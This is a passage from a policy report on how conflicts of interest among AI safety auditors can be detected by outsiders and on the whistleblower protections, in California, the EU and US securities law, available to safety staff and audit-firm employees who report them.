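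A regulator with a full declaration should do better. Cain thinks disclosure can help experienced people who deal with such advice repeatedly, including managers in government agencies, though his experiments did not test this. The journal trial is a reason for caution, since its reviewers had expertise and detailed declarations, yet the declarations did not change their reviews. But a regulator that can order a check, as the FDA can with drug trials, does not have to guess how biased a result might be. Officials in Illinois may need instructions on what to do with the conflicts listed in the audit reports they receive.

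If directors discuss an auditor's ties with the auditor in the room, they may also find it awkward to reject someone they have worked with for years, much as the choosers did with a stranger. The dice experiments suggest that directors should read the declaration beforehand and decide in private.

Researchers could test much of this by copying the design of the journal trial. They could send the same safety assessment to a few hundred security specialists and officials, include the evaluator's full declaration in half the copies, and compare how safe each group thought the model was. A third group could receive the declaration with instructions on how to respond to it. The journal's reviewers never had such instructions.

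## How outsiders check what auditors declare

An auditor who hides a conflict of interest usually benefits only while nobody finds out. Take Halden, the firm that audits a developer's safety framework for $1 million a year and also sells the developer consulting. Suppose Halden would lose the audit if it declared the consulting contract. If it hides the contract and someone finds out, it loses the audit anyway and pays a $4 million penalty.

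With a 5% chance of discovery, Halden gains $750,000 on average by hiding the contract (95% of $1 million, minus 5% of $4 million). Hiding it would lose money on average only if the chance of discovery rose above 20% or, with the chance still at 5%, the penalty rose above $19 million.

Discovery could also damage Halden's reputation, which would lower both thresholds. Many auditors who leave out a tie make no such calculation, because they don't see the tie as a conflict. Outside checks help with them too, since an honest auditor who learns of an omission can correct it.

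### Payment records

American medicine has a record of payments to doctors that doesn't rely on the doctors' own disclosures. Makers of drugs and medical devices must tell the federal government what they pay doctors, and the government publishes the payments in a database called Open Payments. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services developed the database in 2013, according to *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* (Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky, 2025). A doctor who leaves a consulting fee off her disclosure form can't expect the company to omit it too, because the company can be fined for that.

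Researchers were matching declarations with payments before the database existed. In 2007, five makers of artificial hips and knees began publishing their payments to surgeons. *Accuracy of Conflict-of-Interest Disclosures Reported by Physicians* (Okike et al., 2009) compared those payments with what surgeons declared at a large orthopaedic meeting. The surgeons had declared about 71% of the payments, and about 79% of those directly related to their presentations. Surgeons who had left a payment out most often explained that it was unrelated to their talk.

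Journalists at ProPublica built a similar database, Dollars for Docs, from the public records of seven drug companies. *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2012) used it to check papers by doctors who had received especially large sums. Of the papers that carried a disclosure statement, more than two-thirds did not mention the payments in the database. Wayant and colleagues (2018) used Open Payments itself and found that about a third of the oncologists who wrote up a group of cancer drug trials had not fully disclosed their payments.

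These rates are hard to compare because the researchers chose different doctors and counted different payments. They also don't measure how often doctors lied, since some may have followed a journal's rule that required them to disclose only relevant payments, and companies sometimes report payments wrongly. But each mismatch gives an editor a specific question to ask, which a declaration alone does not.

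A payment database also misses some ties. *Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting* compared orthopaedic surgeons' declarations with Open Payments in six categories, including royalties, consulting fees and shares. The researchers had to drop five other categories, among them paid employment, unpaid consulting and seats on editorial boards, because the database had no equivalent. Matching names can also take extra work. When Chhabra and colleagues could not find an author in the database, they searched Google, LinkedIn and employers' websites.

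A missing declaration is easier to catch than a false one. UpToDate and DynaMed, two online references for doctors, collect financial information from contributors every year and exclude anyone who doesn't provide it, according to *Examination of Potential Industry Conflicts of Interest and Disclosures by Contributors*. To check whether a completed form is true, someone needs a second record to compare it with.

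### Inspecting the auditors

Financial auditors have to let a public overseer, the PCAOB, look at their files. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose a sample of audits and read the working papers. They also examine how the firm tracks its staff's investments and the other services it sells to clients, so they can find ties the firm has overlooked.

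Much of what PCAOB inspectors find stays private for a time. If a firm fixes a weakness in its quality controls within 12 months, the PCAOB does not publish that criticism. This gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly, but investors may never hear about them.

The penalties can be large. In September 2019 PwC agreed to pay more than $7.9 million to settle a case with the SEC, without admitting or denying its findings. According to the SEC, PwC had carried out 19 non-audit projects for 15 audit clients without properly informing their audit committees, which a PCAOB rule required it to do. For one client, it had helped design and install software used in the financial reporting that PwC audited. The SEC blamed weak internal controls, which left the directors responsible for judging PwC's independence without the information they needed.

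Inspection works partly because firms don't know which audits the inspectors will choose. According to the SEC, a PCAOB employee who joined KPMG in 2015 brought confidential inspection plans with him, and others at the PCAOB, including one who hoped for a job at KPMG, later leaked more. KPMG staff used this information to review and improve the paperwork for audits that were about to be inspected.

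In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty over the stolen lists and a separate scandal in which staff cheated on training exams. The inspections mostly concerned the quality of KPMG's audits, not its ties to clients, but knowing in advance which files will be inspected would also defeat a check on independence. If Halden knew that an inspector would skip its file this year, its 5% chance of discovery would fall to almost nothing. The leak also came from a conflict of interest at the overseer, whose staff wanted to work for a firm they were supposed to inspect.

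### A government audit of an AI rule

An AI rule can fail in the same way if the agency enforcing it rarely looks for violations. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, is the clearest case so far. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the New York State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025.

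The Comptroller published the results in December 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance. The 17 instances were only potential violations, and some employers may have had a good explanation, but a few borderline cases would not account for such a large gap.

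The city had particular trouble catching employers that did not disclose their use of AI or did not post an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. Applicants often didn't know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. When an employer published a flawed audit, the city at least had something to examine.

Hidden conflicts of interest are even harder for outsiders to detect than missing bias audits. Anyone can check an employer's website for an audit, but the website doesn't show whether the auditor owns shares in the company that made the hiring tool. The Comptroller's review covered employers' compliance, so it doesn't show how many auditors had such ties.

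RiskTemplate says the Comptroller's 13 recommendations are pushing the city to look for violations itself. A later report from his office examined the city government's own use of AI. According to City & State (2026), the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. The longer list is progress, but it doesn't show how many tools the agencies left off.

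### Journalists, critics and rival evaluators

Reporters have found ties that no disclosure form would have revealed. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told her that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

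METR's answer matters because an investigator whose husband already sat on the board would have had a much more serious conflict. Readers would also want to know when OpenAI first approached him, which the answer leaves out. Asking about a spouse's financial interests, as the FDA's rule does, would not reveal a possible future board seat.

Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials told her that the research community has always been small, which makes it harder to find a reviewer with no friends among the people under review.

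Other evaluators could check the work itself. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge their quality. If a second team ran the same tests and found a danger the first had missed, readers would have reason to ask about the first team's ties. This could reveal the effect of a conflict that nobody knew about.

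A second team needs similar access to check an auditor's work. METR is so far the only evaluator with the highest level of access at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, so nobody else outside the company can repeat the parts of METR's work that depend on that access. The researchers who signed the September letter suggested that companies admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as their own safety staff.

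Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models, though Curi notes that fierce competition makes this unlikely. A competitor would have little reason to go easy on the company it reviewed, but it would have a strong reason to exaggerate any fault it found.

### Which checks exist for frontier AI

| Check | What it catches best | What it tends to miss | Does it exist for frontier AI? |
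|---|---|---|---|
| Payment records | Undeclared fees and shares | Friendships, unpaid work and the need for access | No |
| Inspection by a public overseer | Undeclared services and poor record-keeping | Ties in files that inspectors don't open | No |
| Government audit of enforcement | An agency that isn't looking | The ties of a particular auditor | Not yet, because the main rules on auditors have not taken effect |
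| Journalists, critics and rivals | Marriages, job moves and announced partnerships | Private contracts and small gifts | Yes, but only when someone takes an interest |

California's AB 1405 registry, which opens in 2029, will list auditors' names and services but not their ties, so outsiders won't be able to check declarations against it. It could still help reporters and researchers identify auditors to look into. The Illinois audit reports that begin in 2028 will contain declarations, but outsiders will have no independent record of payments to compare them with.

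American charities must make their tax returns public, and these are the nearest thing outsiders have to a payment record. Private foundations must list their grants in them, so an outsider can sometimes trace a donation to an evaluator. The returns are much less useful for finding out what a foundation owns. In *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Protos examined the filing of Good Ventures, the foundation that Kevin Bass accuses of funding METR with Anthropic stock. The filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and names hundreds of publicly traded stocks, but it groups private investments into general categories. It does not name Anthropic, so it can neither confirm nor refute the part of Bass's claim about Anthropic stock.

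The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, has come closest to questioning an evaluator. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating AI companies. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covered the evaluator METR. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CBS News report that the FTC planned to request information from METR.

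On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents. Each demand is about 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that demands to third-party organisations would follow.

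None of the reported topics is an evaluator's ties to the companies it tests, though the request for marketing materials could bring them up. If a company told customers that an "independent" firm had checked its model, and that firm also had a large sales contract with the company, the FTC could ask whether the claim was deceptive. The FTC has not said it is looking into this. By 4 November it had taken no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). No regulator was publicly known by then to have asked an AI evaluator about its conflicts of interest.

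In 2024 the FTC studied the partnerships that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had formed with OpenAI and Anthropic (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). That study was about competition, but in a similar one the FTC could ask AI companies to list every evaluator they had paid, supplied with free computing or hired staff from. It could then compare those lists with what the evaluators had published.

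Congress can also ask questions. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, in a letter to Sam Altman, objected that OpenAI had given "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" to study the Hugging Face break-in. Senator Josh Hawley relied on the same investigators' findings when he opened an inquiry and sent OpenAI 16 questions. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified before Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September. His written statement in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) covers the break-in, wider patterns in the risks from AI agents, and how to anticipate future incidents.

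A legislative hearing could be a good place to ask an evaluator about its ties, because the answers would be public and a false one could be a crime. But legislators choose their subjects based on the news, and they rarely follow up each year to check whether the answers have changed.

### When scrutiny goes wrong

Some critics care more about an evaluator's politics than its independence. TheBlaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) attacks METR for its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The article repeats a New York Post report that METR grew out of a research centre led by Christiano, who once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It is fair to tell readers this, but the article also says that METR's links create opportunities for fraud and corruption, without giving evidence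 of either.

Such attacks can make real conflicts harder to discuss. Readers who dislike the outlet may dismiss the facts along with the insults, and an evaluator under attack may see every question about its ties as hostile. A claim's popularity is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Bass's post about METR had nearly 5 million views when Protos covered it, and Protos said it had not checked whether his claims were true.

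Scrutiny can also put the evaluators who disclose the most at a disadvantage. Gyges based part of his case against METR on its own statement about its staff's social ties. This was fair, since METR published the statement so that readers could take it into account. But an evaluator that had published nothing would have given him less to quote, so others may choose to disclose less. Critics could weaken that incentive by asking every evaluator the same questions and reporting which ones refused to answer.

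Outsiders also depend on companies for much of what they need to know. House members asked OpenAI to provide its internal logs of the Hugging Face break-in by 24 August, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI provided only some of them, a week late. Contracts with evaluators are at least as private. A reporter can find a marriage or a job move in public sources, but she would probably need someone inside the company or the evaluator to reveal a secret consulting fee.

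## Whistleblower protection for safety staff and auditors

An insider who reveals a hidden tie between an auditor and an AI company may lose her job, her shares or her next contract. Whistleblower laws forbid such retaliation, but each law protects only certain people who report certain things to certain recipients. Most protect reports of lawbreaking, and an evaluator who hides a conflict of interest may not have broken any law.

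Two invented cases help show where the gaps are. Lena, the tester with $2 million in unvested shares, learns that her company's head of safety never told the board that his bonus depended on the launch date. Ruth, who works for the audit firm Halden, learns that the firm has concealed its $4 million consulting contract with the developer it audits.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

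In early 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million at stake. He refused to sign. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted him among eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left.

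OpenAI changed its exit terms after press coverage. Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024) reports that the company told CNBC it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, even if the person had not signed the exit papers. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the clause unless it also bound the company. A spokesperson apologised for changing the wording so late.

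Even if OpenAI never took anyone's shares, the threat could keep people quiet, because departing employees could not know that the company wouldn't carry it out. The exception for mutual promises also left some former employees bound. The change concerned criticism, so it did not free anyone to reveal confidential information, such as the terms of an auditor's contract.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop withholding vested pay from people who criticised them over AI risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent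 expert organisation. They also asked them to tolerate open criticism and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

Being able to report anonymously to an independent organisation would suit Lena well, since her complaint is about someone senior in her own company, but less so Ruth if that organisation were Halden.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Lena qualifies because she tests models for dangerous abilities, but a bookkeeper does not, even though a bookkeeper is more likely to notice the developer's payments to Halden.

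A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues mention only the catastrophic risk ground when they criticise the law as too narrow, but the ground covering violations of SB 53 is probably more useful for reporting a conflict of interest.

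SB 53 does not require anyone to disclose a conflict, so the head of safety's silence about his bonus does not violate it. Lena would have a stronger case if she could connect his silence to something the law covers. He might have approved safeguards that her tests showed were too weak to prevent a catastrophe, or the company might have published a materially false account of how it managed that risk. The law would then protect her report of the danger or the false statement, and she could mention the bonus as part of the explanation.

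She would also have to choose the right recipient. SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. If the company punished her for a protected report, she could sue. Once she showed that the report had contributed to the punishment, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

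SB 53 does not protect Ruth, because she does not work for the developer. For the same reason, it does not protect embedded evaluators, even if they work beside covered employees every day and use the same internal tools.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, fills part of the gap by protecting employees of any company who report to the government or a manager what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. From 2029, when the state's independence rules for AI auditors take effect, Halden's contract would probably break those rules, and Ruth could report it with protection from retaliation by Halden. Until then, she would need to identify another law that Halden had broken, such as one against fraud.

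Illinois protects roughly the same safety staff as California. Once the Illinois rules on audit reports apply in 2028, it will be easier to argue there than in California that leaving out a conflict of interest breaks the law. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, and New York is the exception.

### The EU directive and the AI Office's channel

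The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers far more people. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed workers, volunteers and shareholders, along with people who work under contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It would therefore cover Ruth and most embedded evaluators, as long as they learned of the problem through their work.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true and concerns a breach. They can report inside their organisation or go straight to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports. Going to the press is riskier, because the directive protects it mainly when the authorities have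 failed to act in time, when the public faces an imminent danger, or when a report to the authorities would be likely to bring retaliation or achieve nothing.

Whether a hidden conflict counts as a breach depends on who hid it. Notified bodies, which check certain high-risk AI systems, must be independent by law, so revealing that one had a secret consulting contract would be reporting a clear breach. The case is less clear for an outside evaluator of a general-purpose model, because only the voluntary code requires it to be independent. Ruth would have a good case if the developer had given the AI Office misleading information about Halden in a report that the AI Act required. If the developer had just left the contract out of the report, she might still be helped by the directive's coverage of conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it.

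Unusually, the directive also protects organisations. It forbids retaliation against a legal entity that the whistleblower works for, and its examples of retaliation include blacklisting and cancelling a contract early. An evaluator that lost access to a developer's models because of a report might argue that this was similar retaliation.

All of this works through the national laws of EU countries. An employee in San Francisco can use the AI Office's channel, but she would probably struggle to rely on, say, Irish law if her California employer fired her for it.

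### US securities law and a stock-market listing

American securities law protects people who report that a company has misled investors. Three rules matter here, and they cover different companies.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders or violations of SEC rules to a federal agency, Congress or a manager. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court decided that the act also protects employees of a publicly traded company's private contractors. Ruth could therefore have a claim against Halden if the developer were publicly traded and she reported that the two firms had deceived its investors. Protection is less certain for an embedded evaluator from a non-profit that takes no fee, because a court might not regard the non-profit as a contractor.

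The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applies to private companies as well as listed ones, since both can defraud their investors. However, the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Act protects only people who reported to the SEC before the retaliation, so someone fired after telling only her manager cannot use it. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive between 10% and 30% of what the SEC collects. Internal auditors and compliance staff usually have to report internally and wait 120 days before they qualify for this award.

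SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities law violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones. An exit agreement that banned all criticism, with no exception for reports to the SEC, could violate the rule even if the employee never tried to report anything.

A public listing therefore changes less than it seems to. Anthropic's staff can already report suspected fraud against its private investors to the SEC. Once its shares are registered for public sale, Sarbanes-Oxley will also protect staff who report it only to a manager, and more people will rely on what the company publishes about safety.

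Suppose a listed developer tells investors that an "independent" auditor has approved its safety framework but doesn't mention the $4 million it pays the auditor for consulting. Ruth could reasonably call that misleading. Lena would have a weaker case over her boss's concealed bonus, unless the company had told investors that its safety staff had no financial interest in the launch date. In both cases the company could argue that the omission was too small to affect investors' decisions, but Ruth and Lena would need only a reasonable belief that it was fraud.

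The law is much clearer about a company's financial auditors. The SEC has rules on their independence, so an employee of an accounting firm who reports a banned consulting contract is reporting a breach of those rules. No equivalent federal rules exist for firms that audit AI safety.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a breach of federal law related to AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders, including foreign governments, steal AI technology.

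The bill's main advantage is its test of danger. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have had similar protection for decades, and that courts have not made them wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. Lena would not need to show that more than 50 people might die, but she would need to show more than a hidden bonus, since no federal law requires AI safety staff or evaluators to disclose their interests. The bill would protect her if she reasonably believed that the head of safety had ignored a serious danger, whatever his motive.

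Commentators describe the bill's coverage differently. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that it protects current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues instead attribute the protection of contractors to a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026. The broader version would cover a freelance tester but might not cover Ruth, because she works for a firm that has a contract and is not a contractor herself.

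The bill would also override clauses that force employees to settle disputes in private arbitration. According to Legal 500, whistleblowers would have six years to file a claim but would receive no reward for reporting.

Congress had not passed the bill when Legal 500 described it on 5 November 2026. Grassley had tried in late September to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The defence bill was also unfinished on 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described efforts to add chip export limits to it. If neither measure passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again in the next one, where Democrats will control both houses.

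### Who has protection for what

| Law | Does it protect a report of a hidden conflict? | Staff of AI companies | Audit firm staff and embedded evaluators | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if the report reveals a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Only those who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | No | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate |
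| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Only if hiding the conflict breaks a law | Yes | Employees, against their own employer | Government agencies, managers, and colleagues who can investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes for notified bodies; for evaluators of general-purpose models, only if it points to a breach of the AI Act | Yes, including former staff | Yes | The organisation, national authorities or the AI Office; the public in limited cases |
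| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only if it suggests fraud on shareholders or a breach of SEC rules | Yes, once the company is listed | Probably for a listed company's contractors; unclear for unpaid evaluators | Federal agencies, Congress and managers |
| Dodd-Frank | Only if it suggests a breach of securities law | Yes, listed or not | Employees, against their own employer | The SEC |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | It stops companies from blocking a report to the SEC, on the same subjects | Yes | Yes | The SEC |
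| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Only if it reveals a breach of federal law on AI or a serious danger that the company has not dealt with | Yes | Independent contractors, according to Legal 500; unclear for an audit firm's employees | Government and the company itself |

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

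The dismissals followed an investigation into a leak. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, was involved. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

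OpenAI says the safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR they had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company repeated its explanation on X after the researchers went public.

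The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it first. He calls the stated reason a pretext.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him in person that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

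Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company didn't have a problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published evidence of a leak, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. Disappearing messages are a common security precaution, as Korbak says, but they also destroy evidence that might have cleared the researchers. OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little about former employees. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it also has a less respectable motive, because giving a precise reason for an earlier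 dismissal made the company look worse.

In the earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that retaliation is hard for anyone in her position to prove. A series of disputed cases is a reason for suspicion, but any large employer will sometimes dismiss a critic for an unrelated offence.

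SB 53 might protect some of what the researchers did. All three worked on safety, so they may count as covered employees. Balesni discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a board member, but he would have to show that he was reporting a specific danger arising from OpenAI's activities. His public estimate that AI is more than 10% likely to kill everyone is too general on its own. Balesni's conversations with Greenblatt and Korbak's conversations with METR would be harder to defend under SB 53, because outside evaluators are not on its list of recipients.

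This gap matters for conflicts of interest too. If METR asked an employee in Korbak's position whether the people who had rated a safeguard had also built it, a truthful answer could improve METR's assessment, but SB 53 would not stop the company from firing the employee for giving it.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute and did not name the colleagues, but their fear is easy to believe when nobody knows exactly what the three did wrong. The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut its ties with METR. OpenAI has kept those ties so far, naming METR as one of its four assessors on 16 November.

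On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman about the case, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and requested answers by 13 November, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The lawsuit concerns how the company tested dangerous models, but Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed an "internal culture" that puts growth and speed before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Under SB 53, OpenAI's safety staff can also send their concerns to Bonta's office.

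### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to guard some information. A rival that learned how a new model works could save months of research, and a leak could help a hostile government. If each employee could decide which secrets to share with outsiders, a company would soon have few secrets left. Unapproved messaging apps make the problem worse because the company can't check afterwards what an employee sent.

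Even Anthropic, which has given METR unusually broad access, tells its staff not to discuss model architectures with METR's evaluators. Balesni and Korbak wanted to keep models' reasoning visible to humans, which is hard to debate without discussing how companies design their models. An employee trying to help could easily reveal too much in such a conversation.

The argument is much weaker for conflicts of interest. Lena can report that her boss's bonus depends on the launch date without revealing anything about the model, and Ruth can report a consulting contract without describing the software Halden works on. A company might still call the contract confidential, but a rival would gain little from knowing about it.

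Confidentiality is also a poor reason to keep something from the government. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is not liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do so solely to report a suspected breach of the law. This protection covers contractors as well as employees, but it does not cover disclosures to METR, and it would not have helped someone worried about a danger that no law forbids.

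The three researchers asked OpenAI to set clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could list the subjects that employees must not discuss, name the approved messaging tools, and state that employees may always answer an approved evaluator's questions about conflicts of interest. This would help both the company and its staff by making it easier to tell whether an accusation of leaking is genuine or a pretext.

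### Internal reporting policies

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers or breaches of the law internally. The company must update the employee every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company must not share it with that person. This would help Lena if the head of safety is an officer and her concern is serious enough to fall under SB 53.

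OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their own promises. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy forbids retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its October 2024 version, let staff anonymously report possible breaches of that policy. It also promised that non-disparagement agreements would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that such an agreement existed. That last promise addresses a problem that OpenAI's exit agreements had exposed a few months earlier. OpenAI's policy covers more subjects, so Lena could more easily use it to report an undisclosed bonus that did not break any safety rule.

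A reporting channel is of little use if managers ignore the reports. According to Casar's letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. Constantin reports that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

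Ruth would have to start with Halden's internal reporting channel, where the partners who read her report might be the ones who signed the consulting contract. She could write to the developer instead, but it already knows about the contract and may not want anyone else to find out.

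## Changes that would make disclosure reliable

Ruth would not have to risk her job to expose Halden's consulting contract if the developer had to list it in a public register, or if the law barred Halden from selling consulting to a company it audits. Bigger changes would let an overseer inspect Halden's files, or have someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor.

One of the biggest changes would be to stop AI companies from choosing their own auditors. This change has the best experimental evidence, which comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened when factories in the Indian state of Gujarat lost that choice. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators.

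### Better forms, registers and contracts

On a standard form, evaluators would answer a separate question about each kind of tie, including fees, free computing, job applications, and close friends at the company, so they would not have to decide for themselves which ties count as conflicts.

Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. A register would be more reliable if developers also had to report what they gave each evaluator, because anyone could then compare the two lists, as researchers already do with payments to American doctors.

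A second list, filled in by developers, could deter auditors from hiding conflicts more than a bigger fine would. In the earlier example, Halden stood to gain $1 million if its hidden contract went undiscovered and lose $4 million if it was caught, so hiding the contract was profitable on average at a 5% chance of discovery. If the developer's entry in the register raised that chance to 50%, Halden would lose an average of $1.5 million under the same penalty.

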